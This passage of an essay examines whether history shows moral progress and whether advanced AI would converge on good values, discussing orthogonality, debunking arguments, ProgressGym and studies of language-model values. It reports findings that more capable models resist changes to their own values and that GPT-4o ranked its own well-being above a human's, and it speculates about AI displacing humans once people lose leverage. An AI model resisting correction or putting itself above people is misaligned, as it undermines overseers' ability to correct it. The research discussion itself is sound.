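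In most of these accounts, moral truth plays no causal role. Andrés Luco disagrees because he thinks moral facts are natural facts and can therefore be causes. *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) describes his view that moral thinking evolved to help people cooperate by judging what impartially promotes well-being. If the wrongness of slavery consists in the harm it does, that wrongness can cause revolts, and revolts can lead to abolition. Oppression tends to provoke damaging unrest, which is good evidence that the harm has effects, but not that wrongness consists in harm.

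Arvan asks why anyone ought to promote well-being just because moral thinking evolved for that purpose. If the answer is a fact outside nature, Cofnas's debunking applies to Luco's view as much as to Huemer's. If the answer is that promoting well-being serves people's own ends, morality becomes enlightened self-interest, a result Arvan welcomes. He thinks the self-interest Cofnas describes tracks moral truth, so Cofnas has debunked only moral facts outside nature. But Arvan grants that some tyrants and slaveholders may gain from oppression all their lives. It is also hard to see how self-interest could reveal duties to animals, which can't punish people for mistreating them.

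One way to choose between the explanations is to ask when each would lead us to expect liberalization to stall:

| Explanation | Liberalization should stall when |
|---|---|
| Less biased intuitions (Huemer) | Reformers lose influence |
| Self-interest and empathy (Cofnas) | Rulers can safely ignore popular demands |
| Safe conditions (Buchanan and Powell) | Outsiders seem dangerous |
| Wealth (Hanson) | Incomes fall and stay low |
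| Consistency and cooperation (Hopster) | People can cooperate well enough without equal treatment |
| Moral facts as causes (Luco) | Harm to the oppressed no longer disrupts cooperation |

Germany in the early 1930s is a poor test, because incomes fell while fear and hatred of supposed enemies grew. The Gulf monarchies are a more useful one. They became very rich from oil, yet Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962 and let women drive only in 2018, which counts against wealth as a sufficient cause of moral progress. These late reforms fit Cofnas's account, since rulers with oil revenue depend less on their subjects, but they also fit Blunden and Lane's, since kinship there is tight, so we can't choose between the two accounts from this region alone.

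### Why good learners should not drift steadily

In the same Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that a steady trend is the wrong pattern for rational learning. If an ideal learner expected to be more confident of something tomorrow, she would already be more confident today. Suppose she is 60 percent sure that slavery is wrong and is about to hear a debate. She thinks the abolitionist has an 80 percent chance of winning if slavery is wrong and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. A win would raise her confidence to 75 percent, and a loss would cut it to 33 percent. By her own estimate a win has a probability of 64 percent, so the average of her possible future views is

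0.64 × 75 + 0.36 × 33.3 = 60

She expects no change on average. Her views should therefore follow a random walk, which makes centuries of movement in one direction suspicious.

Her calculation depends on her not knowing the answer. If slavery is wrong, her expected confidence rises to 67 percent, because the abolitionist then has an 80 percent chance of winning. Someone who knows the correct answer and looks back should therefore expect to see ideal learners drift towards it. But this doesn't explain why opinion moved the same way on so many issues. If ideal learners were 90 percent sure of the illiberal view on six unrelated issues, the chance that they were wrong about all six would be one in a million. So if liberal values are correct, earlier societies were not ideal learners. Huemer can accept this, because he argues that people slowly overcome bias.

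A discovery can also produce a steady trend if it spreads slowly. Suppose one person in a hundred comes to see that slavery is wrong, and the odds of a person accepting this view double every generation. After five generations 24 percent accept it, and after ten generations 91 percent do. Opinion moves in one direction for about 250 years, although the discovery was made at the start.

This answers Hanson's objection but doesn't support realism, because a mistake can spread the same way. Hanson also points out that beliefs should change fastest when relevant information arrives fastest. Huemer would therefore have to show that people learned much more about morality in the last two centuries than before. Mass literacy and the published testimony of former slaves are plausible sources of that learning, but literacy and wealth grew together in many countries, so their effects are hard to separate.

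### The contingentist dilemma

An argument from 2023, the contingentist dilemma, targets non-naturalist realism, which is Huemer's kind. On this view moral facts have no causal effects, and people know some of them by intuition instead of observation. The argument has five premises:

- **D1.** Contingent influences do much to shape people's moral attitudes.
- **D2.** Either these influences have some relation to the non-natural moral facts or they have none.
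- **D3.** If they have none, they have almost certainly led people away from those facts.
- **D4.** If they have one, they tend to give people knowledge of those facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to work that way.
- **D5.** If people do not know the non-natural moral facts, non-naturalist realism is false.

D1 to D4 together imply that people do not know such facts, and adding D5 implies that the theory is false.

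In this argument, a contingent influence is one that may affect attitudes without reliably connecting them to moral truth. Examples include upbringing, conformity, prejudice and reasoning from whatever values a person already has. Support for D1 comes partly from Huemer himself, who argued that morals have changed too fast for genes to explain. But a non-naturalist can deny that careful moral reflection meets this definition of contingent. D1 then depends on how much of the change came from reflection, which nobody has measured.

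D2 is true by logic. D3 adapts the philosopher Sharon Street's 2006 argument that it would be a coincidence if natural selection had led people to moral truths independent of their minds. David Enoch replied that survival is good and that evolution made people value things that promote it, so their moral beliefs would be roughly right even if moral facts caused nothing. That reply is harder to apply to culture, because almost any moral view can become fashionable.

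The argument rests mostly on D4. Suppose trade leads people to think better of foreigners, which makes wars less common. Researchers can measure each of these steps and predict where peace should spread. If they add moral facts that cause nothing, they can predict nothing more. Huemer could point out that numbers cause nothing either, and few people give up arithmetic for that reason. But mathematicians who disagree can usually check a proof, while people with opposing moral intuitions have no comparable test.

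D5 is the weakest premise, because there could be moral facts that nobody knows. Most non-naturalists would still be very reluctant to accept that nobody knows any moral facts, since they usually claim to know that slavery is wrong.

The argument starts from the premise that some moral progress has occurred, so it can't help show that the trend is progress. It is meant to favour theories that allow for moral knowledge without non-natural facts, such as Luco's naturalism or the view that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions. It doesn't favour complete scepticism about morality.

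### Judging a reform by how it came about

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher try to identify progress without first settling what moral facts are. Blunden and Lane explain the approach by comparing it with medicine. A list of history's moral improvements is much like a list of patients who recovered after taking a drug. The list of patients is poor evidence that the drug works, because the patients may be unusual, something else may have cured them, and the list may omit side effects. A well-run trial guards against these errors, so doctors can trust a drug because of how researchers tested it.

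Anderson and Kitcher think that moral inquiry goes wrong when powerful people conduct it alone, because those people can ignore inconvenient complaints and mistake their own views for what is natural. Their remedy is to give weight to everyone the outcome affects. They also recommend "experiments in living", in which people try a new arrangement and see how it works for all concerned.

Britain's abolition of colonial slavery, which Anderson uses as a case study, passes this test only in part. Slaveowners had allies in Parliament, while no enslaved person could vote or sit there. But the former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Mary Prince published accounts of their lives, and a large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 made it hard to claim that slaves were content. Parliament therefore acted in 1833 on much better information than when it had listened mainly to planters and merchants. The settlement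 was worst on matters where the slaves still had no say. The owners received £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. Most of the freed people had to do unpaid work for their former owners until 1838.

The years after emancipation were an experiment in living. Many freed people in Jamaica left the estates and farmed for themselves, and sugar output fell sharply. Anderson would judge the experiment by its costs and benefits to everyone, and by that standard it was plainly a success. But a planter could call it a failure, because he had denied all along that the slaves' interests counted equally.

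Blunden and Lane object that although Anderson and Kitcher claim to judge moral changes by method alone, their method already includes moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral status. That view became widely accepted only recently, so the choice of method may itself reflect the winners' standards. The comparison with medicine also fails here, because doctors who disagree about a drug still agree that fewer deaths are better.

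Blunden and Lane try to restore confidence in universalism by arguing that it helps strangers trust one another. They say explicitly that this does not justify universalism morally. The argument also has limited force against someone who prefers a different kind of society. Moreover, large empires held together for centuries without treating their subjects as equals.

A better defence is that parts of the procedure are older than the values it supports. Courts in many places accepted long ago that a judge should hear both sides and not decide his own case. Planters expected the same in their disputes with each other. The abolitionists were new in applying the rule to slaves, and a planter who resisted needed some reason why slaves were different. Many planters thought they had one, so this defence reduces the circularity but does not remove it.

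The procedure can also count against people who win. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman called Carrie Buck. Her lawyer was a former director of the institution that wanted to sterilize her, and he called no witnesses in her defence. An observer at the time could have seen that her hearing was unfair without knowing how later generations would judge eugenics. Some present practices also do badly on this test, such as trade and migration policies that countries adopt without hearing the foreigners they affect, so the test is not rigged in favour of the present.

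Knowing how a moral change came about can make up for some of the bias in the sample of outcomes. It lets people judge a single reform without a fair sample of societies, but it doesn't show how often reforms come about through a trustworthy process. The evidence about the process is also incomplete, because a movement that wins can preserve its speeches and pamphlets and forget the threats and bargains that helped it.

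### Direction without a goal

To show that good changes are more common than bad ones, someone would have to explain why societies keep the good ones. Sauer tries to do so in *Moral Teleology*. He thinks social change has a direction but no final destination, and that no law of history guarantees that direction. In his account, larger populations bring together strangers who have to find fair terms for cooperation. Contact with other ways of life shows people that many of their rules are optional. Protest movements win rights, and new technology frees people from drudgery. Institutions then preserve these gains so that each generation can build on them.

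Sauer compares this to the way people in the Colombian Amazon prepare manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. The poisoning this prevents develops over years, so the cooks don't know why the steps matter and have to copy them faithfully. Sauer thinks that good institutions also contain more knowledge than any of their members have. He accepts the awkward consequence that moral progress depends on people being conformist, deferential and even gullible.

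Storage could give change a direction even if the changes themselves had no tendency to be good. Suppose a society makes ten good changes and ten bad ones, and its institutions keep nine of the good ones and six of the bad ones. The society improves. The argument then depends on why good changes should last longer, and Sauer gives several reasons. Pointless rules tend to disappear because nobody has much reason to teach them, and arrangements that let more people cooperate have an advantage over those that don't. He adds that successful movements change society and failed ones mostly don't. That is true, but it does not show that the successful movements were good, since the Bolsheviks and the Nazis also succeeded for a time.

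Sauer says that if he is right, we should see fairly steady improvement with some setbacks, rather than patternless drift between improvement, stagnation and decline, and he thinks we do. However, the endpoint effect makes drift look like steady improvement to anyone who judges by present values. Sauer partly avoids this by naming his measures, which include well-being, political participation and milder punishment. He also says that progress starts only once certain mechanisms are in place. Unless he can identify those mechanisms in advance, he can explain any society's failure to improve by saying it lacked them.

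Institutions can preserve bad practices as well as good ones. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, and conformity helped sustain the custom because a girl with unbound feet might not find a husband. Badly prepared manioc eventually harms the people who prepare it, so the community has some chance of noticing the mistake. Slavery, by contrast, harmed people who had no say in whether to keep it. Institutions are therefore more likely to discard a harmful norm when the people it hurts can vote, strike, leave or rebel.

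## What the biases do to the inference about AI

Some people who think history has a moral direction expect advanced AI to follow it. Singer thought that reasoning, social beings even in a remote galaxy would tend towards impartiality, and an AI system might be such a being. Set out in steps, the inference is:

- **A1.** Over history, human cooperation and moral concern have widened.
- **A2.** A steady pressure caused this, such as the gains from cooperation or the force of moral reasoning.
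- **A3.** The same pressure would act on any advanced agent, including an AI system.
- **C.** So advanced AI will come to value cooperation, or the welfare of others, for its own sake.

The words "for its own sake" matter because a system that cooperates only when it benefits will stop when the benefits end.

The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A system far more intelligent than any human could therefore understand morality perfectly and still care only about making paperclips. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but we can't infer from it how likely a particular AI system is to have them.

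### Two readings of past progress

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes close to making the inference in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), which he wrote while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, just as there are brilliant people who care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much. In place of orthogonality, he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in which intelligence and goals are weakly related rather than independent.

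He argues that if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, education would make people better at getting what they want without improving what they want. He thinks history shows the opposite, because education widened people's empathy and led to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a later essay that also disputes the thesis, begins by quoting him on this point.

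The step from education to abolition is weak. Educated Britons knew about the slave trade for generations before many of them did anything about it, and American professors campaigned for compulsory sterilization. Even if education does improve people's goals, it does so in students who already have some empathy and want other people's approval. Their progress is evidence about how knowledge affects beings with those motives, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. A commenter under Aaronson's essay pointed out that evolution gave humans their drives, while engineers will choose the basic drives of AI. Aaronson called this "very well-said", but it weakens his argument, because an AI system's values would then depend more on its engineers than on whatever drove human history.

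Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted better scientists, and that Nazi academics were mostly second-rate. Persecution did cost Germany many of its best physicists, some of whom helped build the atomic bomb. This shows that a cruel government can drive talented people away, but it doesn't show that talent makes people kind. The war is also only one case, and the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against Germany on land.

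The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are much more doubtful about the argument from history in *Convergence and Compromise*, part of Forethought's series *Better Futures* (2025). They ask about people rather than AI systems, specifically whether most people with power in a world with superintelligent advisers would arrive at an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it. They call past moral progress "at best only a weak argument" for expecting this.

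One of their reasons is the endpoint effect. Another is that three explanations for the spread of liberal values give no reason to expect further progress. The spread may have been a single wave that could easily have gone another way, for instance if China had industrialized first. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, in which case they might not suit an economy where human labour is worth nothing. Or countries may have conformed to one another's values because that made trade easier and war less likely.

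MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people overrate how far values have improved, even by a fixed standard. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, might regret that families have shrunk. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Few readers will count that as a moral failure, but it shows how much our judgment of history depends on the standard we use.

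### How far to discount the evidence

The widening of human concern (A1) is supposed to be evidence of a steady pressure (A2). The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose we would have an 80 percent chance of seeing a trend if there were a steady pressure and a 20 percent chance if there were not. The ratio is four to one, so someone who started out 30 percent confident of a steady pressure should become 63 percent confident. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

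Now let s be the chance that we would see a trend regardless, because of how we judge the past and which evidence survived. The ratio becomes

(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s))

The table gives the results for two people, one who started at 30 percent and one who started at 70.

| Chance of seeing a trend regardless | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 30 percent | Confidence, starting from 70 percent |
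|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 63 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.33 | 50 percent | 84 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 39 percent | 78 percent |
| 80 percent | 1.14 | 33 percent | 73 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 | 30 percent | 70 percent |

As s rises, each person's confidence returns to where it started but does not fall below it, so the biases are not evidence against a steady pressure or against convergence. Someone who had good reasons to expect convergence before looking at history still has them.

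Evidence counts against a steady pressure only if such a pressure makes that evidence less likely. If historians had searched fairly and found that moral concern had not widened, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2 to 0.8, and the first person's confidence would fall from 30 percent to about 10.

The right value of s depends on the evidence. If the evidence is only that more recent values look more like ours, s is almost 100 percent. It is much lower for the laws of the last two centuries, because those records are good and few illiberal countries vanished in that time.

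But the ratio can also be small without any bias, because a real trend can have causes other than a steady pressure. Proving that the trend is real may therefore provide little evidence about its cause. For example, abolition may have begun with one unlikely movement in Britain and spread by force and imitation, in which case the many countries that abolished slavery provide few independent cases. If causes like these would produce a trend 60 percent of the time, the ratio is only 0.8 to 0.6, and a probability of 30 percent rises only to 36 percent.

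### From humans to AI

Even if a steady pressure did widen human concern, it might have worked through features that AI systems lack. Someone who is 39 percent confident of A2, and who thinks A3 is 50 percent likely if A2 is true, should be about 20 percent confident that both are true. That figure is not the probability that AI will be benevolent, since developers might make it so by other means.

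The explanations of moral change differ in what they would need in order to work on AI:

| Proposed cause of wider concern | What it relied on in humans | Whether it would act on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning (Singer, Huemer) | An ability to reason and a wish to justify oneself to others | The ability is likely, the wish is not automatic |
| Empathy (Cofnas) | Distress at other people's pain | Only if training produces something like it |
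| Resistance by the oppressed (Cofnas) | Rulers who needed their subjects or feared them | Only while humans can resist |
| Safety and wealth (Buchanan and Powell, Hanson) | Human responses to danger and comfort | No clear reason to expect the same responses |
| Trust between strangers (Blunden and Lane) | People who could not check one another's motives | Less, if AI systems can prove they will keep promises |
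| Competition between societies | Groups that could absorb one another | Probably, but AI might absorb humans |

Resistance is the clearest example of a cause of past moral progress that may not apply to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many groups won better treatment by persuading, protesting and striking, but that the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day can't do any of these. Developers might also create digital minds that never complain about servitude. If AI became much more powerful than people, humans could be the ones unable to resist.

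For now, people have some leverage over AI because developers can retrain a system or stop running it. A system that treated people well only because of this leverage would resemble a ruler who grants reforms to avoid a revolution. The Gulf monarchies are a discouraging parallel, since oil revenue makes their rulers less dependent on their subjects. An AI system that could run an economy without human workers would depend on people even less.

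Humans are also vulnerable to each other in a way that AI might not be. Thomas Hobbes pointed out that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. This gives everyone a reason to seek agreement with everyone else. An AI system with copies running in many data centres would have much less to fear from any one person.

Blunden and Lane's account of trust comes closest to explaining why anyone would value cooperation for its own sake. On their account, people benefited from holding moral principles sincerely because it helped them earn trust. AI systems might also need to earn trust. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break. A party to such a contract could be trusted to keep it whatever its motives, so the pressure to be sincere would disappear.

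Competition is the most likely of these causes to affect AI. Companies already compete to sell AI systems, and customers tend to avoid ones that deceive them. Groups of AI systems that cooperated well might also outperform groups that didn't. But when human societies competed, the winners often absorbed or destroyed the losers, and there is little sign that competition favoured mercy to outsiders. A future in which AI systems cooperate closely with one another and displace humans, as farmers displaced many foragers, would fit that history well.

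MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a gentler form of competition, in which altruists gain influence because they are more willing to save for the distant future. After enough time, patient investors could own most of the world's wealth. But patience is compatible with almost any goal, including a selfish or fanatical one, and the most important decisions might be made before the altruists had gained enough influence.

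### Expecting convergence without relying on history

Someone who expects AI to converge on good values can give up most of the historical evidence and still have an argument. Developers train AI systems on text in which people argue about what they owe each other, and then reward responses that people like, so these systems aren't a random draw from all possible minds. Such a system might start with something like the motives that moral reasoning requires, and could then reason with fewer factual mistakes and less self-interest than people do.

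MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. They think much moral disagreement may rest on disagreements about facts, or on errors that people would admit if shown them. They also expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, which can only just do something they are badly built for.

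MacAskill and Moorhouse still doubt that more reasoning would lead people to agree about morality. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but can be far apart after 100 miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may be weak evidence that they would still agree after a million years of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that two people could both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest, or which kinds of brain would produce the most happiness.

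They suggest that anyone who finds moral realism confusing can treat it as a prediction that humans, aliens and AI systems, starting from very different places, would reach the same ethical views under the right conditions. Even if that prediction is correct, agreement isn't enough to support the conclusion about AI. On some theories of moral judgement, a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If those theories are right, an AI system could discover every moral truth and not care about any of them.

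This is a strong argument against expecting exact agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse need something close to exact agreement because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. It is a weaker argument against the more modest hope that AI systems will care whether people suffer, since two sets of values can differ widely and still both include that concern. But that hope depends mainly on how developers train AI, and the history of human values adds little support for it.

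### Language models that agree with one another

AI systems might supply the independent cases that history lacks. If separately built systems arrived at the same values, they would resemble Huemer's astronomers, who agree although they work in different countries.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found some agreement of this kind. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome they preferred. They asked each question in both orders, since the order can affect the answer. For each model, they then gave every outcome a score, choosing the scores that best predicted the model's choices. The more capable the models were, as measured by a general knowledge test, the more similar their scores were. "Values" here means only a consistent pattern of choices,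 and doesn't imply that the models feel anything.

The values were mixed. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their own values changed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had preferences that few people would take as a moral discovery. Its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

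Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because their developers trained them on much of the same text. This is Galton's problem again. If the correlation between any two models were 0.5, the 23 models would count as about two independent cases. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study comparing AI models with human legal judgements, adds that most models also have the same basic design, learn by predicting the next word, and are then trained in similar ways to be helpful and safe.

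Models can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models rated transcripts of school lessons, and their ratings correlated much more closely with each other than with those of human experts. Someone without the experts' ratings might have taken the agreement as evidence of accuracy. Ethics has no panel of experts whom everyone accepts, so a shared error there would be much harder to notice.

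In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and self-direction. On their measure, the two countries with the most different values were 0.484 apart, and most of the models were further than that from even the closest country. Of the 21 models they examined more closely, 11 also varied less in their answers than the people of any country.

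Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers deliberately training models to be stable and controllable tools. A realist might say instead that the models have left human prejudice behind and moved closer to the truth, but the pattern isn't uniform. By the study's measure of dispersion, the answers of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, were spread about six times as widely as those of the older GPT-4.1. The answers of smaller models with publicly available weights also varied more than those of the large commercial ones. If greater intelligence drew every system towards the same values, the most recent models should not be among the most varied.

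Mazeika and colleagues attribute the agreement to the original training text, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the later training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, support the first explanation, although they studied wording and not values. They trained a model on about a thousand example metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. Nearly half of the model's metaphors about time still compared it to a river, though none of the examples did. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to change this. So the later training could easily strengthen a preference the model already had, but introducing a new one was difficult.

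It hardly matters for the inference about AI which explanation is right, since in both cases the models agree because of something their developers did in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different developers often give very similar answers even to questions with no single right answer, so models can agree even when there is no truth to find.

The direction of the agreement also suggests that models inherited their values from present-day text. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the diversity of models' answers, reports that the values of language models tend to resemble those of the United States and of English-speaking Protestant countries in Europe, and attributes this partly to who writes most of the text on the Internet. If liberal values became common for reasons unrelated to their truth, models that learned from liberal writers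 would have them too.

Survivorship bias can also affect inferences about AI. Developers test their models before release and retrain or abandon those that behave badly. Researchers who study only released models could find widespread good values even if training often produced bad ones, much as Wald's colleagues saw only the planes that returned. Unlike historians, developers could correct for this by publishing results for the models they rejected.

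### ProgressGym and models of the past

*ProgressGym* gathers nine centuries of historical text and treats moral history as something a machine can learn to continue. It warns that AI systems trained on present values could entrench present mistakes. It aims for systems that learn how human values change, so that they can keep up with moral progress or even anticipate it.

The developers began with two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained both versions further on texts from that century, producing 18 models. Each model stands in for the people of its time. The developers asked it thousands of moral questions and summarised the answers as 19 numbers, which represent its values.

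The paper then sets three tasks. In the first, an AI system sees the preferences of each century in turn and has to keep up with them. In the second, its values have to be close to those of later centuries. In the third, the AI system and the simulated humans influence each other, and the humans' values still have to end up close to those of later centuries.

The developers compared systems that adopted the current century's preferences with systems that extrapolated from earlier ones. Simple extrapolation continues a straight line through the last two centuries, and a more elaborate form fits a curve to the last three.

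| Task | Maximum score | Best score without extrapolation | Best score with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with current values | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Anticipating later values | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Influencing and being influenced | 45 | 38.6 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation made almost no difference, even on the task designed to reward it. With one of the two training methods, it raised the best score for anticipating later values from 23.3 to 29.5, but the other method did better without it. The developers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive, and they ran these tests only on the smaller models.

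The paper's measure of progress has the endpoint effect built in. Suppose there were only three centuries, and the similarity of values was 0.8 between neighbouring centuries and 0.6 between the first and the third. A model's score is the sum of three numbers: its best match with any of the three centuries, its best match with the second or third, and its match with the third. A model with the third century's values scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a model with the first century's values scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. If history had run in the opposite order, the two models would swap scores, although their values would be the same.

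The developers assume that later values are better, whatever those values are. If a society had slowly become more cruel, a system that anticipated the cruelty would get a high score for progress. The developers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but this is true only in the sense that they don't favour liberal values over illiberal ones.

Their texts are also a narrow sample of the past. Nearly all are in English, and about two-thirds of their total length comes from a collection of legal documents. The texts have the same gaps as other written records, and the developers acknowledge that the mix of sources changes over time. If one century's texts were mostly sermons and another's mostly court cases, the change in genre could be mistaken for a change in values.

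Modern influence also enters at several points. Llama 3 was trained on an enormous amount of modern text before it was trained on anything medieval. The developers used another modern model to clean up the historical texts and instructed it to translate old English into modern English. To chart the rise of liberalism, they had GPT-4 rate a sample of texts and trained a simpler program to imitate its ratings. For the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the program's predictions were worse than giving every text the same rating.

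The developers compared the original models and found that their answers about the foundations of morality were very similar across the centuries. They suggest that some basic parts of morality have been relatively stable throughout history. But all the models started as copies of Llama 3, so we would expect similar answers even if medieval people had disagreed with us about nearly everything. The developers also say that their models seem to have only a limited ability to reflect historical values.

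Some later projects avoid parts of this problem. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method for adjusting an AI system as people's values change, instead of predicting how they will change, because that is so difficult. The method represents each person's values as weights on six moral concerns and updates the system to match, so it doesn't rely on assuming that later values are better. However, the paper tests the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so the test depends on how accurately the past was simulated.

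Other researchers have tried to keep modern influence out of the model altogether. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model from scratch on historical text and filtered out anything later than 1913. Even the examples that taught it to answer questions used only words found in historical documents. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for Classical Chinese.

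If the filtering works, such models can't have picked up today's values. But *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, warns that the written records these models learn from are still a biased sample of how people behaved.

Models like these could still provide a better test of convergence than today's commercial systems. Researchers could train one on English texts and another on Chinese texts, all written before the two literatures had much influence on each other. They could then ask both models the same moral questions, let them reason at length, and check whether their answers moved closer together. Agreement between these models would be much more informative than agreement between models trained on the same Internet, though both would still have learned mostly from texts by educated men.
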